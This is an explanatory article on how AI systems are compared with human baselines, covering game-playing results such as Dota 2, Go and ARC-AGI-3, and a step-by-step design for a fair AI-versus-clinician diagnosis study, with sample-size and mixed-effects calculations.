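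OpenAI Five, which controlled a whole team in Dota 2, beat a professional team in April 2019. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI let the public play against it for four days to find out whether players could exploit it. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games in total.

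OpenAI Five's 99.4% win rate in public Dota 2 matches includes games that the human team abandoned, which OpenAI counted as wins. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* gives only 4,075 wins, 3,140 fewer than OpenAI counted. If those 3,140 were abandoned games, excluding them lowers the win rate only slightly, to 99.0%.

It took 459 games before anyone won, but some teams then won repeatedly, one of them ten times. Luck can't explain this, because if every team had the same 0.6% chance of winning each game, even a team that played 100 games would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of winning ten.

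The team that won repeatedly may simply have been very good, so its wins don't prove that it had found a trick. The 115 people who beat OpenAI Five had an average rating near the top of the scale, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman said that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works on hand-programmed bots. Four days may also have been too short to find one. The average player spent two and a half hours playing, in a restricted version of the game with 18 of its 115 characters.

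#### A trick that beats Go programs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a computer search for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The researchers had plenty of time, and they trained an AI opponent solely to beat KataGo. KataGo did not learn between games, so the opponent could keep trying until it found a strategy that worked.

An opposing program found a way to get KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surround the ring and capture it. KataGo doesn't detect the threat in time, and the opponent could still beat it even when KataGo ran ten million search steps per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method and used it without a computer's help to win convincingly against several superhuman programs.

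KataGo's developer then trained the program on positions from such attacks. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes what happened next:

| KataGo version | Search steps per move | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, after further training against attacks | 65,536 | 56% |

The two tests used different attackers, and KataGo searched 16 times as much in the second, so these figures don't show that the extra training cut the attacker's success by nine points. The original attack had won more often against versions without this training, so the training seems to have made attacks harder, but it did not stop them.

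### Average strength and worst-case strength

A program can be superhuman on average and still lose to a fairly simple plan. Its average strength depends on which opponents it faces, while its worst-case strength depends on the best plan anyone can find against it. Suppose a program wins 99.4% of its games against ordinary opponents but only 35% against people who know a certain trick. If one opponent in a thousand knows the trick, the overall win rate falls by less than 0.1 points, which is too little to notice, but it falls to 35% if everyone learns it.

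The number of attempts people get affects what a comparison measures. One match against a champion measures something close to the system's average strength, because the champion has had little chance to look for weaknesses. Thousands of games against the public, with results shared online, come closer to measuring its worst-case performance, and a trained attacker that can play unlimited games comes closer still. Someone choosing a Go program to analyse games cares mainly about average strength, but the worst case matters more to anyone whose opponents can practise against the same system.

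A sceptic of the attack on KataGo might argue that the evidence doesn't show KataGo is weaker than people, because nobody has searched for a human champion's weaknesses in the same way.

That reply is fair, because nobody can stop a champion from learning and then play a million games against them, so this kind of test has no human baseline. A champion who lost to the ring trick would probably watch for it in the next game, whereas a program that doesn't learn between games will lose to it again.

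Small changes to a game can expose an agent's weaknesses without any opponent. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, altered 15 Atari games, mostly in ways that should make them easier. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Pong, they made the opponent stand still after returning the ball. Agents trained on the normal version played worse because they had learned to track the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

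About 130 people also played, and their scores rose clearly in 13 of the 15 games. The agents' scores fell in most of them, and even IMPALA, which coped best of the agents trained directly on screen images, lost more than half its score in ten. These human scores are much more useful than the tester's because they are new and come from ordinary players. However, everyone played the normal version first, for up to half an hour, and the altered one last. Some of their improvement could therefore come from practice, which the agents didn't get, though practice can't explain why the agents' scores fell.

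### ARC-AGI and its human panels

The ARC-AGI tests consist of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs them, has published human scores for each version, but the scores mean different things. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, the 98% listed for the first version came from one person who tried all 100 private puzzles. For ARC-AGI-2, which allows two attempts at each puzzle, the leaderboard listed a human panel at 100%, but the benchmark's technical report implies that the average person would score about 53%. An AI that scored 60% would therefore be well below the leaderboard's human score but above the average person's.

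The current version, ARC-AGI-3, has 135 small games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal themselves. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the foundation tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco in 90-minute sessions. Each person saw a game only once and had one attempt at it. ARC Prize paid them for the session, plus $5 for each game they completed. It removed or revised games that were too hard, and each game it kept was completed by at least two people.

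ARC Prize therefore describes the test as 100% solvable by humans. This is true of the panel as a whole, but not of a typical member. In the 25 games whose results are public, people completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. One game had far more players than the others, but giving each game equal weight raises the figure only to 45%. All ten players completed the easiest game, while only two of 14 completed one of the hardest.

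The two-person rule resembles pass@k with people in place of AI runs. If each person has a 30% chance of completing a game, the chance that at least two out of ten will do so is

1 − 0.7^10 − 10 × 0.3 × 0.7^9 ≈ 85%.

Most games that 70% of people fail to solve would therefore still pass. The rule is a sensible check that a game can be solved, but "solvable by people" is a much lower standard than "solved by most people".

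#### How the scoring treats people who fail

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't only record whether an AI finishes. It also counts the actions the AI needs. *VISTA* (2026) gives the formula for each completed level:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 115%.

A level that the AI doesn't complete scores zero. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives an example in which people need 10 actions, the AI needs 100, and the AI scores 1%. Later levels have more weight, and an AI that stops partway through a game can't score more than the weight of the levels it has completed.

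"Human actions" originally meant the number of actions taken by the second-best player. ARC Prize found that one lucky choice could determine that number, so it switched to the median, which raised scores by only about half a point. But the median includes only players who completed the level, while an AI that gets stuck scores zero. The baseline therefore represents better performance than an average person's.

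The public results make it possible to estimate how much higher for some games. Ten people played the game labelled ft09, which has six levels. Four completed it, and the others completed three, two, two, one, none and none. The levels have weights from 1 to 6, which add up to 21, so someone who completed three levels could score at most (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or 29%. Even if everyone had played as efficiently as the baseline on every level they completed, the ten would have averaged only

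(4 × 100 + 29 + 14 + 14 + 5) ÷ 10 ≈ 46%.

An AI that scored 60% on this game would be 40 points short of the human baseline and still ahead of the average player.

#### From under 1% to 99.9%

The best AI models scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on games that are not public, depending on the software that connected the model to the game, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the other also keeps its earlier reasoning.

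ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare models from different companies on the same terms. The second setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, since people remember what they were thinking a minute ago without writing it down. In that setup, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

The 99.9% is the highest of six results at different reasoning settings. The lowest was 96.7% and the average was 98.3%, so choosing the best added at most 1.6 points. In the standard setup, the six results ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, too wide a spread to be explained by luck, and more reasoning generally improved the result.

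Some conditions favoured the AI. People tried about nine games in a 90-minute session, or roughly ten minutes per game, and the $5 bonus depended on finishing games, not on using few actions. This gave them good reason to press buttons quickly and see what happened. They might have used fewer actions if they had known that every action counted, so Astra's lead in efficiency could be smaller than it looks. The bonus is less likely to explain the difference in completion, since it rewarded finishing.

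### How far the claims about games hold

Atari agents are called superhuman because they outscore a tester who had two hours' practice and, in some games, beat the world record. Updating the tester's scores would probably change little, and neither baseline can support a claim about regular players.

Professional Go players have improved since AlphaGo's match, but probably not enough to match programs in ordinary play. Opponents who know how to attack a particular program can beat it. OpenAI Five's result doesn't depend on an outdated human baseline, because people and the AI played each other, but it applies only to the restricted version of Dota 2 used in April 2019 and to opponents who had four days to learn how to play against it.

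Of these results, the ARC-AGI-3 one is the most reliable as a comparison with the general public. ARC Prize tested people only months before Astra, and choosing among settings added very little to Astra's score. The baseline also leaves out everyone who failed, so Astra's lead over an average person is probably larger than the published comparison suggests, at least in completing the games.

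## Running a fair comparison, step by step

Comparing an AI system with people involves eight decisions, all best made before collecting any answers. This section illustrates them with an invented study in which several hospitals want to know whether a language model diagnoses patients from their written records more accurately than the hospitals' own clinicians do.

### 1. Write the claim and name the people

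The testers begin by writing the claim they hope to publish: "In 2026, this model diagnosed written cases more accurately than clinicians at our hospitals working without AI." That claim determines whom they should recruit. They should draw clinicians at random from the staff list, because volunteers may be unusually confident or have more free time.

A claim that the AI beats the best clinician would be harder to support, because the top score in a sample tends to rise with the number of people tested. Burnell and colleagues also note that the uncertainty of the top score is difficult to calculate. A percentile claim, such as "better than 90% of our clinicians", is safer.

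The testers also decide how large a difference would matter to the hospitals. They settle on five points.

### 2. Give new questions to both sides in the same period

Old questions may have leaked into the model's training data, and their answer keys may follow outdated guidelines. The testers therefore pick random patients discharged in the past month, and the model and the human participants answer within the same four weeks.

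Rewriting old questions would be cheaper, but *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) warns that a wording change that makes no difference to people can make a question easier or harder for AI. Rewritten questions therefore need to be tested on both people and AI.

People who wrote or reviewed a question shouldn't answer it. *Humanity's First Exam* followed this rule, and one of its reviewers also sorted people's wrong answers into genuine mistakes and those caused by faults in the question. This is good practice as long as reviewers do the same for the AI's wrong answers and don't know whose answers they are reading, so that they don't excuse only one side's mistakes.

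The number of questions depends on the smallest difference the testers want to detect. For each question, they will subtract the clinician's mark from the model's, which gives 1, 0 or −1. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for such paired comparisons:

number of questions = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation of the differences)² ÷ (smallest difference)².

The 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. A pilot suggests a standard deviation of 0.5, which means that exactly one side is right on about a quarter of the questions. The testers therefore need

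(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5² ÷ 0.05² = 784 questions.

Detecting a difference of two points would take 4,900 questions. If the two sides answered different questions, the study would lose the benefit of pairing, and each side would need about 70% more than 784. A stricter false-positive rate also raises the number. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers trials of how AI affects people's performance, recommends a rate of 0.5% for new causal claims. That rate would raise the requirement here from 784 questions to about 1,330.

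All these numbers are valid only if the questions are unrelated. Miller found that on one reading test with about 16 questions per passage, the true standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. The simplest solution is to ask one question per patient. When related questions are unavoidable, testers can give them less weight. In its 2024 forecasting tournament, for example, Metaculus counted a group of three related questions as one and a half.

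The figure of 784 allows for luck in the choice of questions but not in the choice of clinicians, which can matter just as much.

### 3. Choose what to match

Testers can give both sides the same number of attempts, the same time, the same money or the same information, but rarely all four.

| What both sides get | Question it answers | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | How good is one answer? | Against AI, if users would normally run it several times |
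| Time | What can each deliver by a deadline? | Towards AI, if the deadline is short |
| Money | Which is the better purchase? | Towards AI, if the cost of checking its answers is left out |
| Information | Who reasons better from the same material? | Against people, if they normally examine the patient or ask a colleague |

Whether each side gets one attempt or the same amount of time can decide the winner. Suppose a programmer fixes 60% of bugs and spends an hour on each, while a model fixes 40% and spends ten minutes on each. With one attempt each, the programmer wins. In an hour the model can make six attempts, and if the bugs are equally hard and the tests catch every bad fix, it fixes 1 − 0.6^6, or about 95%, of them. If nobody can tell a good fix from a bad one, the extra attempts don't help and the programmer still wins. In METR's RE-Bench, the winner also changed with the time limit.

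The information people are given can have the same effect. In the image tests by Kang and colleagues, seven of the 20 models beat people under some viewing conditions but not others. On one of the ten benchmarks, changing the viewing conditions shifted people's accuracy by 24 points. People's accuracy also fell by 16 to 21 points when they chose from the original two to five options instead of only two. Kang and colleagues recommend showing people the question first with unlimited viewing, because this is closest to how models take the test. If a question depends on small details, people should also be able to zoom in, or the report should state that the screen limited what they could see.

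The hospitals want to know how good one answer is, so the testers allow both sides the same number of attempts and give them the same text and medical reference works. Clinicians have up to 15 minutes per case. The testers record time and cost for both sides so that readers can also compare them on those measures.

### 4. Fix the version, the runs and the selection rule

Before collecting any answers, the testers publish a plan that specifies the exact model version, its settings and instructions, the number of runs, and how they will combine the runs into one score. If they chose any of these afterwards, they could pick whatever made the model look better. They also use the same version throughout, since a company could update its model during the study.

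Even a fixed version gives different answers from run to run, so the testers plan to run it five times and report the average mark. Miller advises against lowering the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its answers are, to make it more consistent, because the study would then measure a model that behaves differently from the one people use.

A plan can also let the model answer five times and submit the answer it judges best. The whole procedure counts as one attempt. If the testers want to try several models or instructions first, they should use separate practice questions to choose among them.

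Metaculus settled on its method before the results of its 2024 tournament were known and planned one main comparison, between a team of top bots and a team of professionals. Comparing every bot with the professionals would have made it too likely that some bot would do well by luck. In the interim results, one bot ranked 40th among the bots but first when Metaculus compared each bot with the professionals.

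### 5. Compare one with one, or a team with a team

The testers compare the model's average run with individual clinicians. To see what would happen if they didn't, suppose they had paid five clinicians to answer every question. All five get half of the questions right, all five miss another tenth, and each has a 45% chance of getting each remaining question right. Their average is 68%. The model's runs vary as in the earlier example, so it averages 70% and gets 75% of the questions right at least once in five runs.

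| AI | People | AI score | Human score | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | One answer | 70% | 68% | AI by 2 |
| Any of five right | One answer | 75% | 68% | AI by 7 |
| One answer | Any of five right | 70% | 88% | People by 18 |
| Any of five right | Any of five right | 75% | 88% | People by 13 |

People gain more from five tries than the model does because different clinicians make different mistakes, while the model mostly repeats its own. Even the last row doesn't compare working teams, since a real team has to agree on one answer. To compare teams, the testers would have five clinicians discuss or vote on each case, and combine five runs of the model by vote.

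### 6. Decide whether people may use AI, and check

The hospitals' claim is about clinicians working without AI, so the testers ban its use. They hold the sessions in a supervised room and record the screens, because a written instruction alone probably wouldn't be enough. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists unauthorised AI use among the threats to a trial. Existing records of human performance, such as the solving times in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, can also reflect help from AI.

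Cheating reduces the apparent gap between people and the model. If a fifth of the "unaided" participants secretly submit the model's answers, a true gap of 30 points shrinks to 24. Testers can ask participants about AI use in an anonymous survey afterwards. They can also compare people's wrong answers with the model's, since many identical mistakes would be suspicious.

If the claim were about clinicians as they now work, with AI, they should all use the same version of the same assistant. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* points out that the assistant's randomness adds noise to the human scores, because each person sees only one of the many answers it could have given. The study therefore needs more questions. With enough money, the testers could randomly assign clinicians to work with or without AI and obtain both baselines.

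### 7. Grade blind

The graders shouldn't know who or what wrote an answer. The testers can copy most of the procedure from the emergency-room experiment by Brodeur and colleagues. In that experiment, the same graders marked everyone's answers in one format and also tried to guess who or what had written them.

The testers also shuffle the answers, limit each to a single diagnosis and slip some in twice to see how consistently the graders mark.

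### 8. Analyse by question and by person, and report every run

Twenty-eight clinicians each answer 28 of the 784 questions and average 68%. The model averages 70% over five runs, a lead of two points. If the choice of questions were the only source of random variation, the standard error of that lead would be 50/√784, or 1.8 points.

The clinicians differ too. According to *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, a tutorial for psychologists, an analysis that treats only the questions as a random sample risks conclusions that hold only for the people tested. The solution is a *mixed-effects model*, which estimates both kinds of variation together:

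score = average for the AI or for people + ease of the question + skill of the clinician + noise.

If clinicians' accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error of the lead with k clinicians is about √(1.8² + 8²/k). The table shows the effect of having different numbers of clinicians share the same 784 questions.

| Clinicians | Questions each | Standard error of the lead | 95% interval for a two-point lead |
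|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 196 | 4.4 | −6.6 to 10.6 |
| 8 | 98 | 3.3 | −4.6 to 8.6 |
| 28 | 28 | 2.3 | −2.6 to 6.6 |
| 112 | 7 | 1.9 | −1.8 to 5.8 |

The top row is still too optimistic, because four people are too few to estimate how much clinicians vary. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* quotes advice to use at least four readers, and preferably more, to generalise to other readers and cases. That study used 17. Four readers might be enough to confirm a 20-point lead, but not a 5-point lead.

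With 28 clinicians, the chance of detecting a real five-point difference is only about 57%, instead of the planned 80%. Reaching 80% would take about 40 clinicians and twice as many questions. With 20 clinicians or fewer, no number of questions would be enough. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* explains how to work out how many clinicians and questions a test needs, and the testers should have done so before settling on 784.

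Their interval includes zero, so they can't say the model is better. It also extends past their five-point margin, so they can't claim parity. They can report that the model is somewhere between 2.6 points behind and 6.6 points ahead.

Someone might instead count a question as right if any of the model's five runs got it right, but still allow the clinicians only one answer each. The model's score would then rise to 75% and its lead to 6.7 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.3. This would turn an inconclusive result into a statistically significant lead for the model, even though no new answers were collected. Picking the model's best whole run instead would add only about 0.7 points on a test this long.

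The testers can protect readers from this by publishing the marks of every run and every clinician, including people who dropped out. They can also check their method by comparing two runs of the same model as if they were different systems. If the analysis often finds a difference, it is clearly wrong. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a test of this kind. The paper also cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, which would make the true margins 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as the published ones.

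### AI against debaters and fundraisers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, followed most of these steps for persuasion, a task with no correct answers to score against. They preregistered four experiments and ran them between October 2025 and May 2026. The first three covered 10 UK policy positions and had members of the public hold text conversations with a human or AI persuader. The score was the change in the listener's agreement on a 100-point scale, relative to listeners who had discussed a non-political topic with an AI.

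The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, world-championship debaters and professional canvassers. They could earn cash bonuses of up to £1,000, which gave them a reason to try hard. They were online at the same time as the AI models, and software randomly assigned each arriving listener to a human or an AI. AI beat the debaters by 6.0 points and the canvassers by 5.9.

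The debaters then got a second chance, with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. This is generous to the human side, but AI still beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points. The group was different this time (43 debaters instead of 56), so coaching may not fully explain the smaller gap.

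In the same experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down. It normally sent almost 300 words in under a second, while debaters sent about 54 words after a minute and a half. The models didn't reliably keep to a word limit, so the researchers reset the target every day:

new target = (debaters' average − share of data collected × model's average so far) ÷ (1 − share of data collected).

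If the debaters average 51 words and a model averages 61 in the first half of the study, the model must average (51 − 0.5 × 61) ÷ 0.5 = 41 words in the second half to match them. Matching the AI to human speed and length reduced its effect by 4.2 points, which put it level with the coached debaters.

Both results are fair, but for different questions. A campaign choosing between chatbots and paid staff for text conversations should look at the AI working at full speed. Someone who wants to know whether AI argues better with the same number of words should look at the slowed version. In that version, the study found no advantage over coached experts, but this isn't enough to show that the two argue equally well.

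The study gave both sides the same period, topics, audience and chat program, but not the same preparation. The AI's instructions used the strategy that earlier research had found most effective, while the debaters got no feedback on how persuasive they were until the coaching. People also couldn't paste text or type while waiting for a reply. These rules kept AI-written text out of the human conversations, but they also stopped people using prepared answers and probably slowed them down. The researchers didn't tell listeners whether their partner was human, though many could probably guess from the speed of the replies. Slowing the AI made listeners rate it as more humanlike.

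The fourth experiment used only Claude Opus 4.6, because it had performed best in the earlier ones. Choosing the model this way was fair because it was then tested on new listeners. These listeners could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000. AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

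The analysis allowed for differences between persuaders as well as listeners, so the claim extends beyond the people who took part. It is still limited to text conversations between strangers, and it depends on when the researchers measured the effect. In a follow-up 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its lead over people was 1.5 points.

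### Without the money for new human scores

Testers who have to reuse an old human baseline can still publish a sound claim if they word it narrowly and give it an expiry date. *STREAM (ChemBio)* has a useful rule for reports with no human baseline: they should explain why a comparison isn't appropriate or feasible and justify whatever they use instead.

A tipping-point calculation can set the expiry date for a claim that AI outperforms people. If people would have to improve by six points for the claim to fail, and could plausibly improve by at most two points a year, the claim should expire after three years. Claims about people who use AI, and claims that people are still ahead, should usually expire within months because AI changes so quickly.

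A small yearly retest can show whether to end a claim early. If ten new clinicians answer 40 of the old questions each year, and their scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, their average has a standard error of 12/√10 = 3.8 points. A retest of this size would probably detect a change of ten points but not one of three. Averaging three yearly retests reduces the standard error to 2.2 points, which is more useful as long as people's scores change slowly. The testers have to keep the questions private for the retests to work.

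Some professions already collect human scores that could serve as a baseline. Everyone who reads mammograms for the UK's breast-screening programme takes regular tests as part of quality control. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* used ten of these tests, with 60 cases each. An AI read all 600 cases in 2023, when some of the human scores were 11 years old. If testers gave the AI each new test when the readers took it, they would always have a concurrent baseline, with very little extra work.

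### The strongest claim for each design

The table uses the hospital example. When published, each sentence also needs the model version, the test date and the margin of error.

| Design | Strongest sentence it supports |
|---|---|
| Human scores from 2024, average of the model's runs in 2026 | "The model scored higher than 50 clinicians did in 2024 without AI." |
| The same, with a small retest linked to the old scores | "We estimate that the model now leads comparable clinicians by about four points." |
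| New scores from four clinicians | "The model scored higher than these four clinicians on cases like these." |
| New scores from many randomly chosen clinicians, one attempt each | "The model diagnoses written cases more accurately than our clinicians do without AI." |
| The same, with the whole interval inside a margin set beforehand | "The model and our clinicians are equally accurate to within five points." |
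| Five AI answers, any of which can count, against one human answer | "On 75% of the cases, at least one of the model's five answers was right." |
| One AI run against the best of many people | "The model scored higher than everyone who took this test." |
| AI alone against people using a named assistant | "The model alone is more accurate than our clinicians are with this assistant." |
| Clinicians randomly assigned to work with or without AI | "Access to this model makes our clinicians more accurate." |

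The sixth sentence doesn't mention people because that design can't support a comparison with them.

### Is it worth the cost?

Money is probably a large part of why most of the benchmark papers reviewed in *Measuring what Matters* have no human baseline. At ten minutes per answer and $150 an hour, the clinicians in the invented study would cost about $20,000, and the larger version with an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference would cost twice that. That is a lot of money for a university group, but a company about to advertise its model as better than doctors can easily afford it.

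Large differences are much cheaper to confirm. A test with about 112 questions and ten clinicians would cost $2,800 and have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference. Testers with a small budget can therefore check claims of large leads and skip claims of small ones.

### Experts who won't work without AI

Experts willing to work without AI are becoming hard to find. METR (2026) tried to repeat its study of how AI affects the speed of experienced software developers, who chose their own tasks. A growing number declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. It concluded that the results were not a reliable measure of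 how much AI speeds up developers.

This is a serious problem for any claim about unaided professionals. Testers can solve part of it by choosing the tasks themselves, so that participants can't hold any back. METR is considering fixed tasks, as well as shorter sessions with higher pay. People could still refuse to take part, and nobody knows whether those who refuse would do better or worse without AI than those who accept. Testers should at least report how many refused.

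People's unaided skill may fade as they rely on AI, so a new unaided baseline could be lower than an old one. One compromise is to allow AI for only part of the work, as *TasteVal* did. If hardly anyone in a profession works without AI, a comparison with unaided professionals has little practical use, and testers should compare the AI with professionals who use AI.

### Should we test teams instead?

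In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) object to pitting AI against people. They argue that benchmarks steer research, so researchers who keep testing whether AI can beat people will build systems that replace them. They want researchers to ask how much more people can achieve with AI, and to measure whether people learn from it and know when to trust it. They also cite evidence that improving an AI's solo accuracy can make a human-AI team perform worse, because people find it harder to predict when the AI will be wrong.

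This is a good argument for testing teams when people will work alongside the AI, as they would in most hospitals. It is a weaker argument against comparing AI with people, and Kulveit and colleagues still propose cheap tests of AI alone for every model. They would add simulated users for quick checks of how well a model works with people, and real participants for systems close to release. They expect shared testing platforms to lower the cost, but warn that simulated users probably show too little of the bias, fatigue and variety of real ones. For the same reason, simulated people would be a poor substitute for real people in a human baseline.

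Old scores and unequal attempts can also distort tests of people working with AI. To measure what each adds, researchers need to test people without AI and AI without people, in the same period and on the same tasks. In the first team benchmark that Kulveit and colleagues suggest, some developers would fix software problems alone, some would work with AI, and an AI would work by itself. In the trials by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone scored higher on diagnosis than physicians who could consult it, which a study of only physicians with and without GPT-4 would not have shown.
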